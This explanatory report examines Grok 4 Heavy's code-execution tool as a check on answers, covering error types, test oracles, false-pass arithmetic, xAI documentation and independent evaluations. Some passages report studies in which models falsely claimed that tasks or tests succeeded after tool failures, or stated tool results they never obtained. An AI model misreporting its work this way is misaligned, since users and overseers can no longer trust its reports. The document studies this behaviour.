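# Grok 4 Heavy and code execution as a check on language model answers: how it works, whether it reduces hallucination, and what it costs

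## How running code can check an answer

Grok 4 Heavy is an AI system that the American company xAI released in July 2025. It runs several copies of one language model on a question at the same time and gives them a code execution tool, a sandboxed Python interpreter in which they can run programs they have written and read the output. A language model composes text by predicting likely continuations, and a false sentence can be as likely a continuation as a true one. An interpreter carries out a program's instructions and returns the result, so a model with this tool may be able to check its answers before giving them. How much the tool helps depends on the kind of mistake the model has made and on what the program compares the answer with.

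### Four kinds of error

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true, though researchers also use the word in other ways. Only 35 percent of recent papers on the subject define it as confident incorrectness, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), and the literature also applies it to faulty reasoning, unfaithful summaries and even openly uncertain answers. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an inaccurate internal picture of the world that shows in the output, and distinguishes it from planning errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes the failure to admit uncertainty. For computer code, the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) counts both programs that fail to run and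 programs that run but do the wrong thing. None of these definitions establishes which false statements a program can catch, so it helps to sort the statements by how they came about.

In the simplest case, the model sets up a calculation correctly but gets the wrong number. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a report by the research group Epoch AI, describes a similar error, in which Grok 4 correctly stated what "dozen" means and then got it wrong on the next line. xAI commissioned the report, but Epoch kept editorial control. A code interpreter almost eliminates arithmetic errors, provided the model uses it for the calculation.

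In a reasoning error, the model does the arithmetic correctly but computes the wrong quantity. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) lists typical cases from word problems, such as skipping an operation, giving a total instead of the required remainder, or leaving out a coupon or tax partway through. If the model reasons the same way when it writes a program, the program reproduces the mistake exactly.

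Wrong recall means the model states a false date, name or formula from memory. Most such facts are not built into Python, so a program helps only if it can compute the fact or look it up.

The last kind is a false report of what the model did, which can undermine the code check itself. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already visibly failed. They point out that a crashed test runner does not justify saying "the tests pass". Under an ordinary prompt, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8 percent of replies. Most of these claims came under pressure. In the first three models tested, the rate reached 85 percent when the user forced a choice and stayed near zero when the request was neutral. Requiring the models to fill in separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action lowered the overall rate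 to 0.8 percent.

Whether a model replies honestly after a tool fails also depends on how the tool reports the failure. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found no dishonest replies when the tool returned an explicit error, but a rate of up to 45.3 percent when it returned the status "ok" with an empty, stale or corrupted value. Sometimes the tool never runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 traces from proprietary models that contained no tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in the same output. The surrounding software took the final answer and stopped, so the answer stated a result the model had predicted. Anyone relying on a code check should therefore read the interpreter's log rather than the model's account of it.

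### The steps of a code check

A code check starts with a claim precise enough to be proved false, such as "three trucks are enough" rather than "a few trucks should do." The model turns the claim into a program and obtains an expected result, which can be a value, property or behavior. It then runs the program, compares its output with the expected result, and accepts the answer, revises it or abstains.

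The program depends on the kind of answer being checked. When the answer is code, the expected results come from tests. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop formally. The model writes a program C and a set of tests, each with an input X and an expected output Y. An executor runs C on X and returns the actual output. If that output equals Y for every test, the loop ends. If not, the model receives the failed input, the expected output and the actual output, and writes a new version of C. When the answer is a number, the check can start from the answer instead. *ProgCo* (2025) prompts the model for a Python function that takes only the proposed answer as input, works back from it to the conditions in the problem, and returns True or False, with True as the expected result.

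When a comparison fails, the error may be in the answer, the program, or the expected result. *BiVerify* (2026), a method for mathematical problems, therefore uses the evidence from a failed check to revise either the answer or the plan for checking it. A false pass, in which the check accepts a wrong answer, is harder to notice because the model has no reason to look again.

When repeated revisions keep failing, it makes sense for the model to abstain, which means declining to answer instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading of models discourages abstention, because a guess sometimes earns a mark and admitting uncertainty never does.

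### Where the expected result comes from

Software engineers call the source of a test's expected result a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviewed 83 studies in which a language model wrote the oracle or acted as one. It proposes judging an oracle by the source one would cite to defend its verdict. Just over half of the studies had no written specification to cite. The paper ranks these sources by conceptual argument rather than by measured error rates, but the ranking fits the experiments reasonably well.

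Tests that a user supplies are the most independent of the answer, because their author had not seen it, but there may be too few to catch every error. HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, has an extended edition with 80 times as many tests, and some programs that pass the original tests fail the extended ones.

When a model writes its own tests, it bases them on the same reading of the question as its answer. Chen and colleagues studied four models from 2024 and found that 77 to 90 percent of the individual expected outputs in their tests were right, but only 44 to 59 percent of whole test suites were free of errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 94.5 percent of HumanEval at the first attempt, but only 87.2 percent after two rounds of revision with detailed feedback from its own tests. The same procedure with correct tests raised its score to 97.6 percent. On most of the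 benchmarks it examined, *Nexus* (2025) traced roughly 80 to 91 percent of a small OpenAI model's faulty tests to wrong expected outputs rather than wrong inputs.

Newer models mostly write valid tests, and the problem now is that their test suites are incomplete. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the written specifications of 165 applications and asked for complete test suites. It then ran the suites on altered versions of each application, each of which broke one requirement. About 95 percent of the tests by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were valid, but their suites caught only 55.5 and 50.1 percent of the altered versions, respectively. Many suites were too small or lacked the combination of inputs needed to expose the fault.

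Tests provide almost no independent check when a model derives them from the answer under test. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 historical changes to three large Python projects and had a model write tests from the faulty code. Between 8 and 17 percent of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version, while only 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed the fault. These were hard cases, because the researchers had picked faults that the projects' own tests missed. Still, the direction of the result is expected, since a test based on what the code does will tend to pass even when the code is wrong.

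Substituting an answer back into the problem tests it against the conditions in the question. Checking a proposed root of a quadratic equation takes one line of arithmetic, and a mistake in the original derivation does not carry over into the check. The idea predates code tools. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022) did this in words, by treating the answer as given, hiding one of the original conditions and testing whether the model could recover it. The check is only partly independent, because the same model decides what the conditions are. *Think Again or Think Longer?* also notes that an answer can satisfy an intermediate equation without answering the question.

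How independent a second program is depends on who or what wrote it. Mughal and Bilal rank a separately developed reference program first, comparison among existing programs second, and agreement among programs from one model last. Even people who write programs separately make some of the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson showed in 1986 with 27 programmers given one specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated that experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent, although voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures. Many of the shared faults came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence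 in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) also found that programs from twelve models did not fail independently, and that programs from a single model were even less independent.

### A worked example: the flagstones

A landscaping company has to move 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each, and a truck can carry at most 2,000 pounds. How many trucks does it need to move them all in one trip? This problem is from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Epoch AI discusses it in a report because it misled almost all the leading models of the time and, at first, the report's author.

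The stones weigh 6,000 pounds in total, and 6,000 divided by 2,000 is 3. A model that has reasoned this way might check itself as follows:

```python
trucks = 3
print(trucks * 2000 >= 80 * 75)   # 6000 >= 6000: True
```

The claim is clear, the program runs without error, the output matches the expected result, and the model accepts the answer. The answer is wrong. This weight test treats the load as if it were gravel, which one can divide at any point, whereas a flagstone has to go on one truck or another. A truck takes 26 stones, weighing 1,950 pounds, and a 27th would bring the load to 2,025. A program that counts whole stones gives a different verdict:

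```python
per_truck = 2000 // 75            # whole stones only: 26
print(3 * per_truck >= 80)        # 78 >= 80: False
print(4 * per_truck >= 80)        # 104 >= 80: True
```

Three trucks leave two stones behind, so the company needs four.

Both programs calculate correctly and differ only in how they translate the question. The mistake is one of reasoning, so repeating the weight test would not expose it. A user who already knew that the answer was 4 could have supplied a test that failed immediately. Tests written by the model would probably repeat the division that produced 3, and a second program from the same model might do the same. Substituting 3 back into the problem helps only if the model restates the limit for each truck in terms of individual stones. A program that simulated the loading, placing stones on each truck one at a time until the next would exceed the limit, would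 find the two leftover stones even if nobody had noticed the difficulty beforehand.

### How far a pass should raise confidence

A pass is evidence, and its strength depends on how often wrong answers pass as well. Let p be the chance that the answer was right before the check, a the rate at which right answers pass, and b the rate at which wrong answers pass, or false-pass rate. After a pass, the chance that the answer is right is

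pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The fraction divides the share of all answers that are right and pass by the share of all answers that pass. Take 1,000 answers with p = 0.7 and a = 0.95. Of the 700 right ones, 665 pass. If b = 0.1, then 30 of the 300 wrong ones also pass, and confidence after a pass is 665/695, or about 0.96. If b = 0.6, then 180 wrong ones pass, and confidence is 665/845, or about 0.79. The second check raises confidence only nine points above the initial 0.7, although it accepts right answers as often as the first.

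How much a pass raises confidence in an answer depends on the ratio of a to b. When the two are equal, a pass leaves confidence unchanged. For example, the weight test accepts both 3 and 4, so passing it doesn't help choose between them. A proof checker, which is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, is at the other extreme. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) treats it as a check without false passes. If b is zero, a pass shows that the answer is correct, at least for the formal version of the statement.

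Measured values of b vary widely, even for one set of tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared the original HumanEval tests with the extended ones for 17 models. Wrong programs passed the original tests 1.5 percent of the time when they came from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31 percent of the time when they came from GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are evidently harder to catch with a fixed set of tests. Yet Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass are more often wrong when a weaker model wrote them. Both findings can hold because p also differs between models. If a is 0.95 for both models, the probability that a passing program is correct is about 0.88 for a weak model with p = 0.1 and b = 0.015, and about 0.96 for a strong one with p = 0.9 and b = 0.31.

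More attempts do not make up for a high b. If a system keeps generating answers to one problem and submits one that passes, extra attempts raise the chance that at least one answer passes, but they do not change the share of passing answers that are right. Iyengar proves that the chance of submitting a right answer levels off at exactly the value of the formula above.

A second check can raise that ceiling if it catches mistakes the first one misses. If two checks each have a = 0.95 and b = 0.6 and their errors are unrelated, an answer that passes both raises confidence from the earlier 0.7 to about 0.85. If both checks share the same misreading, the second accepts the same wrong answers as the first, and confidence stays at the 0.79 reached after one check.

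## What is documented about Grok 4 Heavy

xAI has not published how often Grok 4 Heavy checks its answers by running code, or how often wrong answers pass that check. Both figures are needed to work out how much the check adds to Heavy's answers. xAI has disclosed how it trained the underlying model, Grok 4, to use tools, and roughly how Heavy combines several copies of that model. It has also published benchmark scores, but they are harder to interpret than they look.

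### The launch of July 2025

xAI released Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy on July 9, 2025, and the main source on both is the launch post, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025). The company trained Grok 4 to use tools by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. The tools include a code interpreter and web browsing. xAI wrote that they help "in situations that are usually challenging for large language models," but did not specify which situations call for code. Its one worked example is a search. A user half remembers a popular post about a word puzzle that had something to do with legs, and Grok queries X and the web until it finds a likely match. It runs no program.

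xAI also mentioned "verifiable training data," which it had extended from mathematics and coding to many other domains. With data of this kind, a grader can mark each answer automatically, because the task comes with a right answer or a working test. Training therefore does involve comparison with an expected result, but it is the grader that compares. A user's question comes with no answer key. A model might still learn to check its work in such training, since careful work earns more reward, but xAI reported no measurement of whether Grok 4 did.

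The post describes Heavy in two sentences and a picture. xAI calls the parallel runs "parallel test-time compute," and the picture shows three copies, or agents, working side by side. Epoch AI quotes a slightly fuller description from xAI, in which Heavy runs independent agents in parallel and finishes by "cross-evaluating their outputs." This might mean that the agents write programs to test the competing answers, which would be a code check, or only that they read one another's reasoning and settle on the most convincing answer.

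At the launch event, xAI's team compared Heavy to a study group. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the agents decide by comparing notes, not by majority vote. xAI's team said that often only one agent finds the trick to a problem. Comparing notes can save that agent's answer, which a majority vote would discard, but only if the other agents can recognize that it is right. xAI has not explained how they would do this.

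Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* describes an hour-long launch video in which Grok calculated baseball odds, looked for the xAI employee with the "weirdest" profile picture on X, and generated a visualization of a black hole. The article does not mention Grok comparing a program's output with a test. Musk also promised to give the model professional engineering simulators later. A crash simulator would be an independent source of expected results.

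xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that AI developers usually publish with a new model, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on August 20, fills part of the gap. It covers Grok 4 as developers and web users receive it and never mentions Heavy. It contains no test of hallucination and no account of comparing outputs with tests. Its honesty test looks for lies, meaning statements that contradict what the model itself believes, so a sincere mistake does not count against the model.

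Code execution appears in the card only as one of the tools Grok 4 could use on CyBench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Grok 4 solved 43 percent of them without guidance. Exercises of this type come with an expected result, a hidden string of characters that the agent has to find, whereas most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with one.

Heavy thus has what it needs to perform a code check, but neither the launch post nor the model card describes it performing one.

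### The Python sandbox

xAI's developer documentation is more informative about the code tool itself. It describes the tool as developers use it through the API, the interface by which their own software calls a model. Heavy had no API. Its interpreter was probably much the same, but that is an inference.

According to xAI's *Code Execution Tool*, Grok writes Python and runs it in an isolated environment with common scientific libraries already installed, including NumPy for numerical work and Pandas for tables. Programs cannot access outside networks and have only limited access to files. Nothing persists between requests. Long computations or large datasets may hit time and memory limits, but xAI gives no figures for them.

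These restrictions determine what a program can check. A program in the sandbox can add up a budget or simulate the loading of trucks, but it cannot look up the year of a treaty. For that, the model needs the separate web search tool and must then copy the result into the program, which it may do incorrectly. A check that tries every possible case may also run out of time before it can confirm the answer.

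The documentation lists verification as a use, described as "Double-checking mathematical results or validating assumptions," but doesn't explain how it works. The first code example is a request for the compound interest on $10,000 at 5 percent a year for 10 years, and the program produces the answer rather than checking one. It would multiply 10,000 by 1.05 ten times and get a balance of $16,288.95, of which $6,288.95 is interest. If the model reported the balance as the interest, the answer would be wrong even though the arithmetic was correct. Dividing the balance by 1.05 ten times would return $10,000 but wouldn't reveal that the model had reported the wrong quantity.

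Making the code execution tool available also doesn't ensure that Grok uses it. xAI's *Tools Overview* describes a loop in which the model analyzes the question, then either calls a tool or gives a final answer. If it calls a built-in tool, xAI's servers run the tool and return the output, and the loop repeats. The model can therefore answer at the first step without running any code, so developers who want a check every time have to request it.

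### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Grok's scores on Humanity's Last Exam come closest to measuring the value of its tools. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the exam's 2,500 expert-level questions, which cover subjects from the classics to quantum chemistry and sometimes include images.

| System | Tools | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | None | Full set | 25.4% |
| Grok 4 | Python and internet | Full set | 38.6% |
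| Grok 4 Heavy | Python and internet | Full set | 44.4% |
| Grok 4 Heavy | Python and internet | Text-only subset | 50.7% |

Heavy used tools when it scored 44.4 percent on the full set of questions, although secondary accounts disagree about this. xAI's own chart labels the full-set results "with Python and Internet tools." The company also credits Heavy's 50.7 percent score partly to "native tool use." That score covers only the questions without images, which are easier to handle, so the 6.3-point difference between the two results does not represent an improvement in the system.

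Tools raised Grok 4's score by 13.2 points, or about 330 questions out of 2,500. Grok received Python and web access together, so Python could have contributed nearly all of the gain or nearly none. Search could account for most of it, because the exam covers subjects as varied as classics. Search may also find more than background knowledge, since Heavy's web searches often turned up published write-ups of the mathematical problems Epoch AI gave it.

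Heavy's further gain of 5.8 points, about 145 questions, has a different mix of causes. Heavy had the same kinds of tools as Grok 4 but added more agents and a procedure for combining their work. Some of those agents may have written programs that exposed another agent's mistake, but extra attempts could also have produced the gain without any programs.

Separating these effects would require exam scores for Grok 4 with Python only, Grok 4 with search only, and Heavy with no tools, which xAI has not published. Even a score with Python only would not show whether the programs had checked answers or calculated them in the first place. A net gain can also include questions where a faulty program led the model to abandon a right answer.

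The scores measure accuracy, not hallucination, because a confident wrong answer and no answer both score zero. xAI ran the tests itself, and the results had not appeared on the exam's public leaderboard when Scientific American published its article. The ARC Prize Foundation did independently confirm Grok 4's results on its own abstract puzzles, using problems xAI had not seen.

### Epoch AI's evaluation

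The most detailed outside examination of Grok 4 is a report that xAI commissioned from Epoch AI, and it covers only mathematics. It draws on standard competition benchmarks, problems from its author's blog, and the impressions of two professional mathematicians, Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki.

Epoch AI had only limited access to Heavy. There was no API for it, so the author had to use the version on xAI's website. That version readily searched the web, which made it hard to tell whether Heavy could solve a problem unaided. The two mathematicians used only the standard Grok 4 because Heavy's response times were unpredictable. As a rough substitute for Heavy, xAI suggested running Grok 4 several times through the API and looking at the best solution.

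That substitute probably overstates the system's accuracy, because the person who picks the best solution already knows, or can work out, which one is right. If three agents each have a 0.6 chance of answering correctly and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. The chance that a majority is right is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 0.65. Heavy's accuracy could fall anywhere between these figures, or below them if its agents tend to make the same mistakes. It depends on how well Heavy picks out a correct answer from a set of attempts. A good code check would help with that, but xAI has not described how Heavy does it.

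#### Competition scores with and without Python

Epoch AI objected to one group of xAI's results outright. xAI had reported higher scores on the AIME and HMMT, two American high school competitions, when Grok could use Python. The organizers designed the problems for people working by hand, and some of them become easy with a computer. Problem 15 of the 2025 AIME asks how many ordered triples of positive integers (a, b, c), none larger than 3⁶, make a³ + b³ + c³ a multiple of 3⁷. No model had solved it in the independent tests that Epoch AI consulted, and Grok 4 got it right in only 2 of 100 attempts through the API. A short program is enough:

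```python
from collections import Counter
m = 3**7
cubes = Counter(a**3 % m for a in range(1, 3**6 + 1))
print(sum(n * k * cubes[-(x + y) % m]
          for x, n in cubes.items()
          for y, k in cubes.items()))      # 885735
```

The program counts how often each remainder occurs among the cubes, then counts the combinations of three remainders that add up to a multiple of 3⁷. It finds 885,735 triples. The program produces the first answer, so it has no earlier answer to check. A higher AIME score with Python therefore shows that the model can write programs that solve such problems. That ability is useful, but the score is poor evidence that the model can detect its own mistakes.

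In independent tests on the AIME, the HMMT and a third competition of similar difficulty, Grok 4 averaged 88 percent, against 85 percent for the best earlier models. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to Grok 4 carrying out long calculations more reliably. One HMMT problem asks for the probability that a line through two random points in a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. The official solution builds up from triangles and rectangles. Grok 4 instead set up coordinates and worked through a quadruple integral, and it was the first model in those tests to solve the problem.

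#### Repeated attempts at simple problems

Epoch AI also gave several models the same simple problems ten times each. Through the API, Grok 4 solved the flagstone problem on all ten attempts, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it three times and OpenAI's o4-mini-high never did. But Grok 4 got it wrong about half the time in xAI's web app, and the author could not explain the difference. Because the result varies so much with how the model is accessed, it is weak evidence for any general claim about how prone Grok 4 is to careless errors.

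In another problem, the models had to identify the shape made by gluing together two copies of a tetrahedron along a right-angled face. The tetrahedron has two equilateral faces and two right-angled ones. Joining two tetrahedra usually gives a solid with six faces. Here, two of the six lie in the same plane and merge into a square, so the result is a square-based pyramid with five faces. Grok 4 described it correctly on 6 of 10 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 3 of 10. With so few attempts, that gap could easily be chance. The two OpenAI models tested failed every time.

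Grok 4 always used coordinates to work on the shape, which makes the trap easy to detect because simple arithmetic then shows whether two faces share a plane. Epoch AI calls Grok "careful" on these problems, meaning that it tests a first guess thoroughly enough to notice, at least sometimes, that something is wrong. This is self-verification, but Epoch AI does not report that Grok ran a program to do it.

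This kind of care was not reliable. Grok 4 had misinterpreted "dozen" in one question, and it answered that question correctly on only 6 of 10 attempts through the API. Epoch AI guessed that Heavy would get it right. Heavy did solve the flagstone problem in the web app, and Epoch AI similarly guessed that one correct agent might be enough to show the others their mistake. That is plausible for the flagstone problem, where the mistake is easy to see once someone points out the two leftover stones, but less plausible when the correct answer is no easier to recognize than the wrong one.

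#### What the mathematicians noticed

Naskręcki was impressed that Grok 4 tended to explore ideas by searching repeatedly and writing small Python scripts. Panova also found that it experimented more than other models, working through small examples and looking for applicable theorems. These remarks are the closest the evaluation comes to directly observing Grok use code in mathematical work.

Using code to explore a problem only partly overlaps with using it to check an answer. A script that tries the first few cases of a conjecture may suggest an answer or eliminate one. Whether it protects the user depends on what the model does afterward, and both mathematicians had complaints about that. On one problem from Panova's own research, Grok found obscure and relevant formulas online and then miscalculated the final answer. An interpreter could have prevented this error if the model had used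 it for that step. Naskręcki found that Grok produced incorrect proofs that looked very convincing, and he described its reasoning as "full of gaps," even when he pressed it for a justification.

Grok 4 also did poorly on proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. MathArena, a project that evaluates models on recent competitions, generated 32 solutions to each problem and had Grok 4 compare them in pairs in a knockout tournament. Epoch AI regards this as a rough approximation of Grok 4 Heavy. Human judges graded the winning solutions, and Grok 4's two runs scored 12 and 21 percent. No single solution earned more than 3 of 7 points. Many of the initial responses contained only a final answer, and the tournament could not select a complete proof if none of the 32 solutions contained one. Grok 4 also chose the winners without any outside test of whether the solutions were sound.

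### Two proofs that code would not readily correct

Heavy's most notable mathematical result was a score of 61.9 percent on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where contestants must write full proofs. This corresponds to 26 of 42 points, with each of the six problems worth 7. xAI told Epoch AI that Heavy reliably solved three of the problems and sometimes earned 5 or 6 points on each of the two hardest. xAI graded the proofs itself and did not publish a detailed account of how. It shared Heavy's best solutions to the two hardest problems with Epoch AI, and both contain serious errors.

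One problem is a game in which Alice chooses a rule for connecting cities by road, and Bob then places infinitely many cities, more than one unit apart and with no three in a line. Alice wins if the roads link all the cities without crossing. She can win with a rule that produces a Gabriel graph, in which a road joins two cities whenever the circle with that road as its diameter contains no other city. Heavy used Gabriel graphs and got further with them than earlier models had, but its argument included an inference that holds only for a finite number of cities.

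A program can only test maps with finitely many cities. If Heavy had tested its inference on random maps, every map would have confirmed it, because the inference is valid for finite maps. A finite list of distances always has a smallest entry, but the infinite list 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/3, 1 + 1/4 and so on has none, because its entries keep getting closer to 1 without reaching it. A proof that begins "take the two closest cities" would therefore pass any number of computer tests and still be wrong for infinite maps. To find such a gap, someone has to check where the argument assumes finitely many cities, which running more examples does not do.

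The other problem concerns cupcakes arranged in a circle. Each of n people can divide the circle into n runs of neighboring cupcakes so that every run is worth at least 1 to that person, although different people may need different divisions. The task is to prove that one can hand out the cupcakes so that everyone receives a share worth at least 1 to them. Heavy translated the problem into geometry and misapplied a theorem. It proved only that a fair distribution exists if people may receive fractions of cupcakes. The problem requires whole ones, and Epoch AI's author did not know whether the proof could be repaired.

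This is the flagstone mistake again at a much higher level, but it is harder to catch because this time the conclusion is true. A program that generated small examples and tried every way of handing out whole cupcakes would find a fair one each time, whether or not Heavy's proof was sound. Passing that test is therefore no evidence for the proof.

A more specific test would run Heavy's construction on a particular example and check whether any cupcakes are divided. This could work only if the argument gives a procedure that a program can carry out, and a geometric theorem may guarantee that a solution exists without showing how to find it. The model would also have to write the test to reject fractions. It missed the difference between whole and divided cupcakes in its proof, so it could easily miss it again in the test.

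A proof checker would reject both gaps, as long as the formal statement specified infinitely many cities and whole cupcakes. But someone must first translate the statement and every step of the argument into a formal language, which is much more work than writing a short Python script. xAI has not said that Heavy does this.

### Grok 4.20 and later releases

xAI never offered Heavy as a separate API model, and it retired the original Grok 4 from the API on May 15, 2026, redirecting requests to the newer Grok 4.3, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, a reference page. Researchers can therefore no longer run the missing comparisons on the original model through that route.

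The closest documented successor to Heavy is the multi-agent mode of Grok 4.20, a model from early 2026. *Multi Agent*, xAI's developer guide to this mode, explains the design more clearly than anything the company published on Heavy. The user chooses 4 or 16 agents, which discuss the question, and a "leader agent" combines their discussion into the final answer. Code execution is optional, so a multi-agent answer may have involved no code. Without tools, the agents rely on their training and on reasoning.

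Popular accounts give the agents names and jobs. In Intelligibberish's *Grok 4.20 Turns AI Into a Debate Team* (2026), for example, a "captain" called Grok assigns the work, Harper checks facts online, and Benjamin handles mathematics and code. Neither xAI's developer guide nor its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses these names, though the guide mentions specialization in general terms. The card evaluates the model in single-agent and multi-agent modes but does not describe either mode comparing a program's output with an expected result.

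The multi-agent mode makes code checks harder to audit. By default, xAI returns only the leader agent's tool calls and final answer. Developers can request the other agents' reasoning, tool calls and outputs, but xAI returns these encrypted, for use in continuing the conversation. If one of those agents runs a test and the leader reports that it passed, the user has no interpreter log to compare with the report. Developers also can't use tools that run on their own machines, which would be a natural way to add an independent test. They can still connect tools hosted on a remote server, or run the tests themselves after they get the answer.

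Later announcements emphasize self-checking more and parallel agents less. xAI now also trades as SpaceXAI, and it released Grok 4.6 under that name on August 12, 2026. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026) reports that on longer tasks the company had "started to see more self-testing and verification," with the model checking its work before it moved on. The wording suggests that staff noticed a tendency during trials. The announcement gives no figures for how often the model did this or how many errors the checks caught.

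The newest release is Grok 4.7, from September 21, 2026. Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026) reports that the company had confirmed no date for Grok 4.8 as of December 6. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) goes further than the August announcement by stating that the model "checks its own work more carefully." It does not describe how the checking works, report any measurement of it, or mention a Heavy mode.

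Grok 4.7 scored 38.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of extended work at a computer's command line, up from its predecessor's 20.3 percent. Better checking may have helped, since an early mistake can ruin hours of later work. But SpaceXAI had also moved to a larger base model, trained it for longer and given it harder tasks, and the score does not show how much each change contributed. The 2025 exam results likewise did not separate the effect of Python from that of web search.

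Before the release, Musk said that Grok 4.7 might be a few days late. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the likely reason in *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). The company had penalized long responses too heavily during reinforcement learning, and the model had begun to give up early on hard tasks and check its work less rigorously. This explanation makes sense, because writing a test and reading its output lengthen a response even when the answer was already right. A model trained to be brief may therefore learn to skip the test even when an interpreter is available.

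## What the published hallucination figures for Grok measure

Published hallucination rates for Grok models range from 0.98 percent to 72 percent. Grok 4.5 has two rates, 0.98 and 54 percent, published less than a week apart. Both can be right because the tests differ in their questions, the tools they allow and the totals used to calculate the rates. None of the rates is for Grok 4 Heavy, but they might still show how running code affects a Grok model.

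### Where the 4.2 percent figure came from

The most often repeated figures are for Grok 4.20, whose multi-agent mode is the closest documented successor to Heavy. Build Fast with AI's *Grok 4.20 Beta Explained* (2026), for example, credits "cross-agent verification" with lowering the hallucination rate from about 12 percent to 4.2 percent, a 65 percent improvement over a single model. If this were true, the agents would catch nearly two of every three false statements, which would be strong evidence for Heavy's design.

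The numbers are older than Grok 4.20, which launched in February 2026. TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* (2025) reported that Grok 4.1's hallucination rate had dropped from 12.09 to 4.22 percent, also a 65 percent reduction. xAI's launch post, *Grok 4.1* (2025), compares the model with the earlier Grok 4 Fast. Both models could search the web, and both ran in non-reasoning mode, which means they answered immediately without working through the question first. xAI had trained Grok 4.1 in part to make fewer factual errors on information-seeking questions, and it observed the reduction afterward.

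The post mentions neither code execution nor agents that check one another's answers. Other models graded Grok 4.1's responses during training for qualities such as style and helpfulness, but that is different from agents conferring over a user's question. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the model also had a "Thinking" configuration, which the hallucination figures do not cover.

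The website Verdent describes the multi-agent reduction in hallucinations as "xAI's own published claim," but xAI does not appear to have made it. xAI's April 2026 system card for Grok 4.20 contains no hallucination rate. Intelligibberish's *xAI's Grok 4.20 Uses Four AI Agents That Argue With Each Other* (2026) repeated the 65 percent figure three days after the launch and noted that xAI had published no technical account of the architecture. The figure could still come from a remark by someone at xAI, but more likely someone attributed Grok 4.1's result to the new model's multi-agent design.

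The retellings differ on the starting point for the 65 percent reduction. Intelligibberish measures it from Grok 4.1, which had a rate of 4.2 percent, and that would put Grok 4.20 at about 1.5 percent. Build Fast with AI gives 4.2 percent as Grok 4.20's rate after the reduction.

For the original figure, xAI sampled real questions from Grok's users and split the responses into atomic claims, which are statements that a grader can assess individually. It calculated the percentage of claims in each response that had major or minor errors, then averaged these percentages across responses. This method gives a short response as much weight as a long one. If one response has 1 error in 20 claims and another has 1 error in 2, their rates are 5 and 50 percent. The average is 27.5 percent, although only 2 of the 22 claims, or 9 percent, are wrong. A model can also lower its rate without correcting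 any errors by adding safe claims around a doubtful one.

xAI also used FActScore, a public benchmark of 500 questions about people's biographies. TechRepublic gives Grok 4.1's error rate on it as 2.97 percent. Biographies consist largely of dates, places and job titles, so a code tool would have had little to contribute even if the model had one. In both tests, the two models had the same search tools and differed in their training. The improvement may well be real, but it is not evidence about code or about agents.

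### AA-Omniscience and declining to answer

The main independent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's benchmark, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has a short, exact answer that the designers expect only a specialist to know. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

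Another language model then sorts the responses into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses in these four groups, in that order, the hallucination rate is

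i / (p + i + a).

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often its answers are wrong.

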